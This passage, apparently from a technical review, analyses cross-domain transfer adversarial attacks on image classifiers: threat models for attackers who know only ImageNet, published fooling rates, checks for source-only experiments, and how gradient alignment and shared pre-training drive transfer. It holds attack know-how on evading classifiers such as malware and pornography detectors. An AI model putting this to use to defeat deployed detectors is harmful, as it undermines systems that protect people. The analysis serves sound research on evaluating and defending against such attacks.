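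The premise about data is also plausible, since companies rarely share their labelled data. But the argument needs the stronger premise that the attacker doesn't know the domain. The owner of a bird-identification app can keep every training photograph secret, but can hardly hide that the app identifies birds. An attacker who knows this can look for bird photographs online. Suya and colleagues think attackers can probably obtain large amounts of somewhat similar data for most classification tasks, though not samples from the owner's exact distribution.

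The data are sometimes public. Suciu (2018), in slides on *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, gives the example of Drebin, a malware detector whose dataset is public and whose training algorithm an attacker could guess.

One reply is that the exact labels are much harder to guess than the general task. Richards and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a model to detect types and levels of pain from patients' faces. A patient seeking drugs could collect a dataset of faces, but would probably not know which of medicine's many definitions and classifications of pain the hospital uses. Antivirus products likewise differ widely in how they sort malware into families, and some commercial models have millions of classes.

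These examples show that attackers often lack the owner's label list, but not that they are limited to ImageNet. The patient still knows to collect faces, and the malware author knows to collect malware. The examples therefore support Richards and colleagues' own threat model better than they support a source-only attacker. In that model, the attacker studies the target and builds a dataset for the same general purpose.

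Zhang and colleagues overstate the premise about queries. They write that a large number of queries "inevitably alerts the model owner", but an attack may not need many. In one experiment, Suya and colleagues gave the attacker four source models and used queries only on the images for which transfer had failed. The attack succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for the query-based attack alone. Some attackers can also query as often as they like, for instance if the owner has installed an encrypted copy of the model on the attacker's hardware.

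Still, attackers cannot make queries in some settings. Suya and colleagues give the example of one-way communication, in which a malware author sends a program to a victim but cannot query the victim's detector. The patient in the hospital example cannot query the pain detector either, and many companies use classifiers only internally. Richards and colleagues also assume that the attacker has only one chance, because a failed attack would alert the defender, who could then change the system.

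So even where all three premises hold, the attacker has source knowledge plus whatever they can guess about the target and whatever data they can collect for the attack. Not knowing the target domain is seldom enough to limit them to source knowledge.

A better reason to take this attacker seriously is that the attack saves effort. Qin and colleagues argue that training new source models for every dataset an attacker might come across would be impractical. Suya and colleagues, citing an analysis of real attacks, say that attackers prefer cheap, effective methods that are easy to automate. Someone who wants to attack a thousand different classifiers may therefore train one generator on ImageNet and use it on all of them, even if they could find better data for each. But an attacker who wants to save effort may not use a generator at all. Alecci and colleagues mention research in which social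 network users got past pornography detectors with simple image filters.

### What success and failure show about other attackers

Even if few real attackers are so limited, a source-only success is informative about better-informed attackers, since they could run the same attack. To state this exactly, let S(K) be the highest success rate that any attack can reach against a particular classifier with knowledge K. Then

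S(K) ≤ S(K′) whenever K′ includes everything in K.

Zhang and colleagues' basic attack reduced the bird classifier's accuracy to 32.74%. An attacker with the same budget who also has bird photographs, query access or the weights could therefore do at least as much damage. The attack did little damage to the house-number classifier, but that result sets no upper limit on S(K′), so a white-box attacker might still reduce that classifier's accuracy to almost nothing.

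A failed attack doesn't set an upper limit on S(K), because S(K) refers to the best possible attack and an experiment tests only particular ones. The attack may have failed because of a poor choice of source model, since the source model's complexity is one of the main factors in transfer according to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019).

The attacker may also have stopped too early. When Suya and colleagues ran a targeted attack between ImageNet models for more steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The attacker could observe only the success rate on the source models, which reached 100% almost immediately, so it could not tell that more steps would help.

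The inequality holds only if the better-informed attacker has all the other attacker's resources, the same budget and at least as many submissions. A no-box attacker with a handful of bird photographs and no ImageNet model doesn't meet the first condition, so a source-only success does not strictly bound what the no-box attacker can do. In practice the exception is minor, because anyone can download an ImageNet model.

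The inequality also compares the best possible attacks, so published attacks need not follow it. Suya and colleagues built an attack that uses the top label and its score. It beat the previous best attack for that setting, but an existing attack that uses only the label mostly outperformed it. Similarly, a published attack designed for bird data could do worse than one designed on ImageNet. That would be due to the attacks themselves and wouldn't show that bird data is less valuable.

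Finally, S(K) refers to one fixed classifier, so the inequality does not imply that a defence which helps against well-informed attackers will also help against ignorant ones. Richards and colleagues applied adversarial training, a defence in which a model learns from adversarial examples, to both the source model and the target classifier. When the two models shared few classes, accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 percentage points lower than without the defence. Because both models changed, the loss may come partly from a source model that produces more effective attacks. Even so, an owner would have to test a defence against a source-only attacker to know whether it helps.

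## Indirect access to the target through shared models and test choices

An experiment labeled "cross-domain" can still give the attacker some knowledge of the target. The source model may have been trained on target data, or the researchers may have tuned the attack on the same classifiers they report results for. The source model and the target classifier may also have started from the same public weights, which gives the attacker no extra knowledge but can make the attack look more general than it is.

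### Foreign images with a model from the target domain

According to Zhang and colleagues, the first attempt at an attack from one domain on another was *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, the 2019 paper by Naseer and colleagues. It defines three settings:

- White-box: the attacker has the target model and knows its training distribution.
- Black-box: the attacker has a model pre-trained on the same distribution, but does not know the target's architecture or its data distribution.
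- Cross-domain black-box: the attacker has no access to "(any) pretrained model", its label space or its training distribution, and must learn the attack from a model pre-trained on a "possibly different distribution".

The last two definitions are ambiguous. In the black-box setting, a model pre-trained on the target's distribution contains much information about it, so the attacker can be ignorant of that distribution only in the sense of not having the images. Under the cross-domain definition, the attacker has no access to any pre-trained model but then uses one. This makes sense only if "any" means any model trained on the target's distribution. Even then, "possibly" allows a source model from that same distribution, which would make this the ordinary black-box setting.

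The ambiguity affects how to read the paper's best-known result. According to the abstract, a generator trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images can fool an ImageNet classifier on up to 99% of images at ε = 10. Rates this high come from generators trained against ImageNet networks. Only the training images came from another domain, so these attacks belong to the white-box or black-box setting.

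With an ImageNet network as the source model, the choice of training images made very little difference on a similar target. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against VGG-16 and tested them on VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of the same design. The fooling rate was 98.97% with paintings, 99.56% with comics and 99.44% with ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-152, which has a different design, the same generators reached only 47.90%, 58.18% and 52.64%. At a budget of 16, a painting generator trained against Inception-v3 succeeded on 98.9% of 1,000 test images against ResNet-152, but this attack still used one ImageNet network to attack another.

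These results show that an attacker without the target's images can use other images if they have a model trained on the target's data, but a source-only attacker has no such model.

### A chest X-ray network as the source model

Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues comes much closer to the source-only attacker. They used CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, as the source model and trained the generators on X-rays, comics or paintings. The table shows the generators' fooling rates against three ImageNet networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

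| Budget | Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 10 | Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| ε = 10 | Generator, X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| ε = 10 | Generator, comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |
| ε = 32 | Gaussian noise | 61.07% | 47.21% | 39.90% |
| ε = 32 | Generator, X-rays | 88.12% | 62.17% | 59.49% |
| ε = 32 | Generator, comics | 87.90% | 71.91% | 71.85% |

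Paintings did slightly worse than comics in every column at both budgets.

When both the model and the images come from the X-ray domain, the attack at ε = 10 beats noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by about 4 points on each of the other two networks. ResNet-50 labels 67.72% of the images correctly under the attack, compared with 70.74% under noise. At ε = 32 the attack beats noise by 15 to 27 points, but the attacker may change every pixel value by up to an eighth of its range.

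The paper's conclusion cites success rates of about 88% for X-rays and 72% for comics without mentioning that both were measured with a budget of ε = 32. The 88% applies only to VGG-19; the same generator reached only about 60% on the other two networks.

At ε = 10, comics worked better than X-rays against all three targets, even though the source model's own domain is X-rays. Naseer and colleagues note that X-rays have little texture, and texture is important for deceiving ImageNet networks. The amount of data may also have contributed, because the generators were trained on about 50,000 comics images but only 10,000 X-rays.

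The domain of the source model seems to matter more than the domain of the images. A generator trained on comics against ResNet-152, an ImageNet network, reached 88.84% on VGG-19 at ε = 10, compared with 48.47% when CheXNet replaced ResNet-152. The comparison is imperfect because the two source models also have different architectures, but neither is a VGG network, so neither has the advantage of sharing the target's architecture.

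Even CheXNet may contain knowledge of the target domain. *CheXNet* (2017) describes a DenseNet-121 initialised with weights pre-trained on ImageNet, given a single output for pneumonia in place of its last layer, and then trained on X-rays. Naseer and colleagues do not state how they initialised their copy. If they followed the original recipe, their source model was first trained on the target domain, and their strictest experiment breaks the rule against source models trained on target data.

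That would make the modest fooling rates more informative, since the attacker had more help than the setting allows. A shared origin evidently does not guarantee a strong attack. The DenseNet-121 target has the same architecture as CheXNet and may be close to the network from which CheXNet was trained, yet it had the lowest fooling rate of the three targets. At ε = 10, its fooling rate with X-rays was only 3.5 points higher than with noise.

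The paper's supplement contains a test with a cleaner separation. Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet into two non-overlapping sets of 500 classes and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks on these sets from scratch. Networks trained on different sets therefore share neither classes nor starting weights, although all the images come from the same collection. The test compares two training losses for the generator, but its design would also suit a comparison of two degrees of domain mismatch.

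### Bird classifiers that began from ImageNet weights

CheXNet is an example of fine-tuning, in which an owner downloads a network already trained on a large public dataset (the pre-training stage), replaces its last layer to fit their own labels and continues training on their own images. Owners with little data routinely use fine-tuning because a network that starts from random weights needs far more examples.

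A simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results shows why a shared starting model could help an attacker. Suppose the target starts as an exact copy of the source model, and further training reverses the signs of 10% of its weights. If all its weights are the same size, an attack on the source model lowers the target's total by 80% of the largest possible amount, because 90% of the pixel changes lower the total and 10% raise it. Two models that started from independent random weights would have to acquire this agreement from their data.

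The ResNet-50 bird classifier in the running example almost certainly began as an ImageNet classifier. Zhang and colleagues attack bird, car and aircraft classifiers, each with three architectures, trained with a method called destruction and construction learning (DCL). DCL cuts training images into patches and shuffles them, so that the network has to rely on local details. *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method, tests it on the same three datasets with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and states that both networks "are pre-trained on ImageNet".

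The evidence is less direct for the other two architectures, SENet154 and SE-ResNet101. The documentation for the DCL code, also by Chen and colleagues, refers users who want other architectures to the "pretrainedmodels" software package and gives a training command for SENet154, but it does not state the starting weights. It describes some commands as training "from scratch", but this seems to mean without an earlier DCL checkpoint, since the same phrase covers the ResNet-50 command. All nine of these classifiers probably started from ImageNet weights, but the documents establish this only for the standard ResNet-50 recipe.

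Zhang and colleagues' experiment still fits the source-only attacker despite the shared ancestry. Although the target classifier was trained on source data, the attacker has only ImageNet and ImageNet networks, and learns nothing about birds. The attacker would gain information about the target if a source model had been trained on target data.

The formal statement describes f_t as a classifier trained on the target distribution χ_t, but these target classifiers learned from the source distribution first. The results therefore support a claim about bird classifiers that started from ImageNet networks. They do not show how well the attack would work against a bird classifier trained from random weights or pretrained on other images.

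This shared training also weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' arguments. They averaged the feature maps in a middle layer of VGG-16 for a photograph of a car and found the result surprisingly similar to that from a DCL network with a ResNet-50 architecture, which they call "a completely different target model". Both networks had learned from ImageNet, so the similarity may come from that training rather than from anything that car classifiers and ImageNet classifiers would develop independently.

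The experiment is arguably still relevant in practice despite this restriction, since so many owners fine-tune public networks. But the broader warning to owners of any deployed model would need tests on targets with other origins. For the four datasets of everyday objects and digits, Zhang and colleagues took ready-made classifiers from a public code repository, so the starting weights of those targets need a separate check.

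### Attacks that assume a common ancestor

Some researchers make shared pre-training an explicit assumption. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, vary it while keeping the datasets fixed. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who attacked the bird classifier.) They call the attacker's domain A, the target's domain B and a third domain C, and compare three ways to train the two models:

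- Scratch: both models start from random weights and learn separately.
- Fine-tuning: the target starts from the weights of the attacker's model.
- Common initialisation: both models start from the weights of a third model, trained on domain C.

The attack uses the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full budget in a single step, in the direction that increases the source model's error. The attacker sends no queries. In one experiment, the attacker's model classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the target, which has only 74 training images, classifies handwritten digits from USPS. The third model was trained on house numbers from SVHN. The researchers attack only images that the target otherwise classifies correctly.

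At the largest perturbation budget discussed (0.125 for pixel values between −1 and 1, or about 16 on the usual 0–255 scale), the target kept an accuracy above 80% when trained from scratch, 70.59% when it shared an initialisation with the attacker's model, and 17.53% when it was fine-tuned from that model. Fine-tuning therefore made the target far more vulnerable, while a shared initialisation had a much smaller effect.

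The fine-tuned target did worse against these transferred examples than against examples made by the same method with its own weights. This result compares only two particular attacks, so it does not mean that the attacker benefits from knowing less.

Training the attacker's model and the target from a common starting model did not always help the attack transfer. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports another experiment in which both started from a model trained on MNIST, and then the attacker's model was trained on house numbers and the target on synthetic digits. The attack transferred worse than between models trained from scratch, as measured by comparing accuracy under the transferred attack with accuracy under a white-box attack. The researchers suggest that MNIST's handwritten digits differ too much from the other two domains to be a useful starting point.

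These experiments come closer than the bird experiment to isolating the effect of pre-training, but their attackers know more than a source-only attacker. Both models classify the same ten digits and have the same architecture. When the pre-training domain had different labels from the target, the researchers used another dataset that shared the target's labels. The digit networks also have only five layers, and the size of the effect could be quite different for a large network with a new label set.

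*Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement of shared labels. The target classifiers are ImageNet networks fine-tuned to recognise 65 kinds of everyday object in art, clip art, product pictures or photographs. The attacker has the ImageNet data and assumes that the target was fine-tuned from an ImageNet network. In one setting the attacker has the exact network from which the target was fine-tuned, and in the other they have an ImageNet network with a different architecture.

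Their full attack is not source-only, because it starts from a generator's output and improves it with up to 2,100 queries per image. But they also report results for the generator alone, which was trained with ImageNet images and an ImageNet network and used no queries or target data. The table gives these results at a budget of 8 against two art classifiers. The rate here is the share of all test images that the target labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so it cannot exceed the clean accuracy.

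| Source model | Target fine-tuned from VGG-16 (maximum 72.02%) | Target fine-tuned from ResNet-50 (maximum 80.04%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.43% | 12.14% |
| ResNet-50 | 20.58% | 49.38% |

Each source model was far more effective against its own descendant, so the difference can't be due simply to one being a better source model in general. The table doesn't separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared architecture, because the two always change together. Separating them would require a source model with the target's architecture but weights from a separate training run.

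The difference is about as large for product pictures, where the rate fell from 85.59% to 43.02% when the attacker used ResNet-50 instead of the target's ancestor, VGG-16. For clip art, however, the generator reached only 16.04% out of a possible 76.17% even with the exact ancestor, which again suggests that common ancestry is not enough. Zhang, Song and colleagues say that of the four domains, clip art is the least similar to ImageNet.

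The bird experiment corresponds to the second setting, with a different architecture. None of its four source models (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169) is the direct ancestor of a target. They share pre-training data with the targets, but not starting weights. If the results for art and product pictures also hold for birds, a source-only attacker who happened to choose a target's direct ancestor could do considerably more damage than the bird results indicate.

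Zhang, Song and colleagues also test two attacks that send no queries but still need labelled images from the target domain. These attacks express a target label as a mix of ImageNet labels by averaging the source model's predictions over target images with that label. In the art domain, for example, "alarm clock" becomes 54% "analog clock", 14% "stop watch" and so on.

### Choices made after seeing target results

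Researchers may also use knowledge of the target by running an attack on the target classifier with several settings before deciding which to report. A real attacker would have to choose the settings without seeing those results.

Naseer and colleagues report making such a choice. They found that longer training made a generator more effective against an ordinary ImageNet network but less effective against one hardened by adversarial training. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) when the target was ordinary, and stopped earlier when it was hardened to obtain the best generator. They also blurred the generator's output slightly, using the filter size that had worked best against a hardened network. They examined these effects on the same 1,000 images on which they report success rates against hardened networks.

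At a budget of 16, the blur raised a painting generator's success rate against a hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 from 64.8% to 75.9%, but lowered it against the ordinary version from 99.8% to 97.6%. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is hardened can't tell whether to use the blur. The blur also weakened the attack when Zhang and colleagues ran it in new domains with VGG-16 as the source model, raising average accuracy on four datasets of everyday objects and digits from 65.97% to 77.78%.

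Zhang and colleagues' own attack also involves choices that could depend on the target. It disrupts features at one layer of the source model, for instance after the third pooling layer of VGG-16, and one of its two refinements has four adjustable numbers. An attacker may choose the layer and these numbers by comparing results on ImageNet networks, but not by testing which layer does the most damage to the bird classifier.

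Zhang and colleagues report gains over the best earlier attack of up to 7.71 points on the datasets of everyday objects and digits, and 25.91 points on birds, cars and aircraft. The first gain comes from the refinement that varies the pixel statistics during training, and the second from the one that gives more weight to important features. Based on the published averages, an attacker who committed to the first refinement would gain 7.71 and 23.00 points, and one who committed to the second would gain 4.86 and 25.91. The advantage of choosing afterwards is therefore fairly small in this case.

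The choice of source model can matter much more. Switching from VGG-16 to DenseNet-169 lowers average accuracy under the basic attack from 51.07% to 29.23% on birds, cars and aircraft, but raises it from 59.94% to 66.73% on everyday objects and digits. On ImageNet itself, the attack is stronger with DenseNet-169. An attacker who relied on the ImageNet results would therefore choose well for the first group and badly for the second, with no way to know which case applied.

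Researchers can avoid the problem by tuning on one domain and reporting on another, for instance by using cars to choose the layer and then attacking birds. The bird results would then be a fair test of a method fixed in advance. The threat model should state that the attacker has a second source domain.

### Checks for a source-only experiment

The following checks decide whether an experiment fits the source-only attacker and how far its result extends:

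1. Trace the source model's whole training history, including pre-training. If any stage used data from the target domain, the attacker knows too much.
2. List all the images that went into the design of the attack. None may come from the target distribution, even without labels or only to match one label set to another.
3. Look for the target's labels in the method, including the number of classes.
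4. Count queries and submissions. The attacker may send no queries and submit one altered image per original.
5. Find out which results determined the source model, layer, training length and other settings. The researchers must fix one version without target results and use it against every target.
6. Identify the weights from which the target classifier began. Ancestry shared with the source model does not disqualify the experiment, but it limits the conclusion to targets with similar origins.

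## What similarity between domains means and when it helps the attack

If an experiment passes all of these checks, the attacker had no help from the target domain, so any success must come from something the two domains or the two models have in common. Similarity here can mean several different things, some of which help the attacker more than others.

### Five kinds of similarity

Two domains can be similar in their pixel statistics, inputs or labels, while two models can be similar in their learned features or loss gradients. A model's loss measures how far its output is from a given label, and the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

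| Kind of similarity | What it compares | ImageNet and the bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | The average and spread of pixel values | Both domains consist of colour photographs |
| Overlap of inputs | Which images can occur in both domains | ImageNet includes photographs of birds |
| Overlap of labels | Which classes the label sets share | Many of the 200 species have no ImageNet class |
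| Learned features | The patterns to which the networks' inner layers respond | Both networks may respond to edges and feathers |
| Loss gradients | How each pixel of one image must change to raise each model's loss | Unknown without access to both models |

Measuring any of these kinds of similarity requires target images, the target's label list or the target classifier itself, so an attacker who knows only the source domain has to assume the domains are similar and can't check.

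Domains can be similar in one respect and different in another. Shuffling the pixels of every ImageNet photograph preserves the average and spread of the pixel values, but the images no longer show anything recognizable. Line drawings of ImageNet's thousand categories would have the same labels as ImageNet but almost none of the same inputs. If an owner sorts ImageNet photographs into "indoors" and "outdoors", the inputs stay the same and only the labels change.

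Pixel statistics, inputs and labels are fixed before training, while features and gradients depend on both the data and the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure. The attack changes the pixels of one image to fool one trained classifier, so its success depends most directly on the classifier's gradients at that image. An attacker who relies on similar data assumes that similar data lead to similar features, as attacks on a network's middle layers do, and that similar features lead to aligned gradients, but either assumption may not hold.

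### Why the attack needs some restriction on the target

Some classifiers resist every attack within the budget, no matter how similar the domains are. A classifier that gives every image the same label is a trivial case, but an accurate classifier can also be this robust.

Suppose that any two images from different classes of the target domain differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel value. Now consider a nearest-class rule, which assigns each input to the class that contains the closest image. The distance between two images is again the largest difference in any single value. Let x be an image of class A, x′ an altered version within the budget, and z any image of another class. Then x′ is within ε of class A, because it is within ε of x. Its distance from z is larger than that:

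‖x′ − z‖∞ ≥ ‖x − z‖∞ − ‖x − x′‖∞ > 2ε − ε = ε

Class A therefore remains the closest class. The rule labels every unaltered image correctly, and no perturbation within ε changes its answer.

Even within one domain, whether the attack succeeds can depend on the classifier. In an example where each image is a single pixel value, images of class A have values from 100 to 110, images of class B have values from 140 to 150, and the attacker can change a value by at most ε = 10. The nearest-class rule puts the boundary at 125, halfway between the classes. The attack always fails against this rule because an altered image of class A can reach at most 120, and an altered image of class B can go no lower than 130. A second classifier with its boundary at 112 is equally accurate on unaltered images, but it misclassifies an image of class A that is moved from 105 to 115.

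The condition on the classes is probably easy to meet. With ε = 10, photographs of different bird species would have to differ by more than 20 in at least one of their 602,112 values, and two separately taken photographs almost certainly do. Near-duplicates with conflicting labels would violate the condition.

An owner would struggle to build this rule, because it compares the input with every image that could occur in each class, and the owner has only the training photographs. A rule that searched for the nearest of those would probably mislabel many new birds. Robust bird classifiers may therefore still be hard to obtain, but the argument does rule out any guarantee, based on the domains alone, that the attack will succeed. Even an attacker who knew the target domain perfectly would need some assumption about f_t, for instance that the owner trained an ordinary network in the ordinary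 way.

Ordinary training can also produce robust classifiers, at least on a simple artificial task. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, gave small networks inputs that contained separate evidence for each of several classes. The correct answer was the class with the most total evidence, so the researchers could recompute it after any change to the input. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction but not the correct answer. When the network's hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any budget they tested. Networks with fewer hidden dimensions than classes were vulnerable.

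### Splitting the success rate into three parts

To see where similarity could make a difference, write A(f, χ) for the fooling rate of a fixed attack map M against a classifier f on images from a distribution χ. The attacker cares about A(f_t, χ_t), which equals

A(f_s, χ_s) + [A(f_s, χ_t) − A(f_s, χ_s)] + [A(f_t, χ_t) − A(f_s, χ_t)]

This split is an algebraic identity, not a theorem from the literature. It holds for any models and domains because the added terms cancel. The first term is the success rate on the attacker's own model and data. The first bracket, the data change, is the effect of replacing source images with target images. The second, the model change, is the effect of replacing the source model with the target classifier.

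In an invented example, an attack changes VGG-16's prediction on 95% of ImageNet photographs and 85% of bird photographs, and changes the bird classifier's prediction on 50% of the same bird photographs. The data change is therefore −10 points and the model change is −35 points. The attacker can measure only the 95%. Someone with bird photographs could also measure the data change, even without species labels, because the fooling rate compares VGG-16's predictions before and after the attack. Accuracy under attack could not be split in this way, since VGG-16 has no correct output for many of the species.

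An attacker can learn little about the model change from a high success rate on the source model. Suya and colleagues report that some transfer attacks succeed more often when they run for more iterations. Suppose the source model and the target classifier share a domain, so there is no data change, and an attack already fools the source model on every image. If more iterations raise its success rate against the target from 30% to 60%, the model change shrinks from −70 to −40 points, while the rate on the source model stays at 100%.

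Either change can also be positive. The attacker designed the attack for VGG-16, but it may do better on the bird classifier if that model is more fragile.

The sizes of the two changes depend on which is made first. Replacing the model first would mean measuring the bird classifier's fooling rate on ImageNet photographs. That rate is well defined because the classifier assigns a species to any image, even one of a truck. However, the total change would divide differently between data and model.

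### What domain adaptation theory covers

The best-known theory of how a difference between domains affects a classifier comes from domain adaptation, which studies how to train a classifier in one domain for use in another. In their version, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider two labels, 0 and 1. The learner picks a classifier h from a class H, for example all the networks that a given architecture allows. If err_S(h) and err_T(h) are its error rates in the source and target domains, then

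err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(χ_s, χ_t) + λ

- err_S(h) is the share of source inputs that h mislabels.
- d is the HΔH-divergence. To find it, take two classifiers from H and compare how often they disagree with each other in the source domain and in the target domain. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair in H produces, so it lies between 0 and 2.
- λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. A large λ means that no classifier in H suits both domains.

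With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.2 and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 19%. The full theorem uses a divergence estimated from unlabelled samples and adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target domain. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most half the divergence. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

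The bound doesn't describe a transfer attack, because it relates one classifier's errors on two distributions, whereas the attack also involves a second classifier. It also assumes that the two domains share a label set. No single classifier can be right about both ImageNet categories and bird species unless somebody first decides which labels correspond, so λ has no clear meaning for the bird attack. Finally, the bound is an upper limit on a classifier's error rate, which could reassure its owner, but an attacker would want a lower limit.

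One step of the proof can nevertheless be used. It concerns only how often two classifiers disagree, so correct labels play no part in it, and it works equally well with more than two labels. Let the first classifier be f_s and the second be f_s applied to the output of M. They disagree exactly when the attack changes the source model's prediction. If H contains both, then

|A(f_s, χ_t) − A(f_s, χ_s)| ≤ ½ d(χ_s, χ_t)

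This inequality limits the data change but not the model change, and it is probably too loose to help even with the data change. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better that classifier does, the larger the divergence. House numbers are easy to tell from ImageNet photographs, so the divergence would be close to 2, and the inequality would allow the fooling rate to change by up to about 100 points. The true change could still be small, for instance if M disrupts f_s on almost any picture. The estimate also requires target images, which the attacker doesn't have.

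In *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhang (2021) cite a bound of this type for its original purpose, training a classifier that works in a new domain, and then attack such classifiers. The substitute models they describe for transfer attacks are trained on the target's own datasets or on its outputs, so these attacks don't depend on one domain resembling another.

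### Aligned gradients

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* accounts for the change of model by comparing the two models directly. Let g_s and g_t be the gradients of the source loss and the target loss at the image x_t. If the attacker adds a small change δ to the image, the target's loss rises by approximately g_t·δ, which multiplies each pixel's change by the matching entry of g_t and adds the results.

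The attacker has only g_s. When each value may change by at most ε, the change that raises the source loss most is ε·sign(g_s). It raises a value by ε where the entry of g_s is positive and lowers it by ε where the entry is negative. The resulting gain on the target is therefore

ε·g_t·sign(g_s)

With access to g_t, the attacker would use ε·sign(g_t) instead and gain ε‖g_t‖₁, where ‖g_t‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* writes out this comparison for a budget on the Euclidean length of the change and notes that similar results hold for the pixel budget. For the pixel budget, the share of the largest possible gain that a transfer attack achieves is

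ρ = g_t·sign(g_s) / ‖g_t‖₁

which lies between −1 and 1.

For an image with only four values and g_s = (3, −1, 2, 0.5), the attacker raises the first, third and fourth values and lowers the second. If g_t = (1, −2, −1, 1), the gain is ε(1 + 2 − 1 + 1) = 3ε. The maximum is 5ε, so ρ is 0.6. If instead g_t = (−2, 1, 2, 1), the same change produces a gain of ε(−2 − 1 + 2 + 1) = 0, although a white-box attack could gain 6ε.

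The ratio measures how well the signs of g_s and g_t agree, weighting each pixel by the size of its entry in g_t. In the first case, the pixels with matching signs account for four fifths of ‖g_t‖₁, so the ratio is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the second, they account for half, so the effects cancel and the ratio is 0. The sizes of the entries in g_s don't affect the ratio, because the attacker uses only their signs. For example, the attacker moves the fourth value as far as the first, although the source loss is six times as sensitive to the first.

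Under a Euclidean budget, the ratio becomes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This is about 0.35 for the first target above and −0.21 for the second. The attack on the second target would slightly reduce that target's loss, whereas under the pixel budget it has no effect. How well two models are aligned can therefore depend on the kind of budget.

A low ratio may be enough for a successful attack. In this approximation, a transfer attack with budget ε does as much damage as a white-box attack with budget ρε. If a white-box attack could fool a bird classifier by changing each value by 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 10 would need a ratio of only 0.05. Random signs would seldom achieve that. For an image with 150,528 values to which the target is equally sensitive, the ratio for random signs has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.0026, so 0.05 is about 19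 standard deviations above that average. The low ratio required may help explain how attacks can succeed between domains that have little in common.

The gain depends on the size of g_t as well as on the ratio. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, a target with large gradients is more vulnerable whatever the source model. Strongly regularised models, whose training penalises complexity, tend to have smaller gradients. The paper warns against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms. The gain must also be large enough to carry the image over a decision boundary. In the first example above, with ε = 1, the transfer attack raises the loss by 3. If the label changes only after a rise of 4, this attack fails, but a white-box attack, which raises the loss by 5, would succeed.

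The paper's derivation uses the same correct label for both losses, but it doesn't have to. Only the signs of g_s affect the gain, so g_s can be the gradient of anything the attacker can compute on the source model. Zhang, Zhou and Zhang attack unlabelled images by using a model's own prediction as the label. A source-only attacker could do this with VGG-16's prediction for a warbler, even if it is wrong. For the target, the relevant loss is the one for its original prediction. Both gradients have one entry per pixel value, so they can be compared even when the models share no labels.

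All of this relies on a linear approximation of the loss. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, the approximation should hold for small changes, and for larger ones if the loss has little curvature. A budget of 10 on a deep network may well be too large for the approximation to hold. A generator does not follow the source gradient at each image, so its estimated gain is g_t·(M(x_t) − x_t).

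### Similar data are neither sufficient nor necessary

Two classifiers can have different gradients even when their data match. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each take an image with two pixel values and output "bird" if the weighted total is positive. In every image of the domain, the two values are equal, either (1, 1) for birds or (−1, −1) for everything else. The classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the first value, the one with weights (0, 1) uses only the second, and both are always right.

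An attacker who has the first classifier lowers the first value of a bird image. With ε = 1.5, the image becomes (−0.5, 1), and the first classifier no longer outputs "bird". The second classifier's total is still 1, so the attack doesn't transfer and the ratio ρ is 0, even though the two classifiers have the same inputs, labels and accuracy.

The attack can also work between domains that share no images and no labels. Suppose the images in one domain are (3, −1) for trucks and (−3, 1) for teapots, and those in another are (−1, 3) for gulls and (1, −3) for sparrows. If both owners' classifiers have the weights (1, 1), the total is 2 for trucks and gulls, and −2 for teapots and sparrows. Lowering both values of a truck or gull image by 1.5 reduces its total from 2 to −1. Here ρ is 1, and the attack works as well in the new domain as in the old one.

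Similar data can therefore help only to the extent that they push two training runs towards aligned gradients. Stevinson and colleagues found with their artificial task that the strength of this effect varies a great deal. In their account, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of its hidden layer's outputs. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so changing the evidence for one class also affects the network's scores for others, and the attacks exploit this interference.

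Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and measured transfer between them, with 45 pairs for each of three kinds of training data:

| Correlation in the training data | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None: evidence for each class appears independently | 5% |
| Paired: evidence for each class appears together with that for one other class | 33% |
| Global: the classes form a ring, and evidence for neighbours tends to appear together | 98% |

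Both networks in each pair learned the same task from the same distribution, and the models in this experiment were more than 95% accurate. The attacks still hardly transferred when the evidence was independent, because such data let each network arrange its features at almost any angles. The ring, in contrast, forces all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

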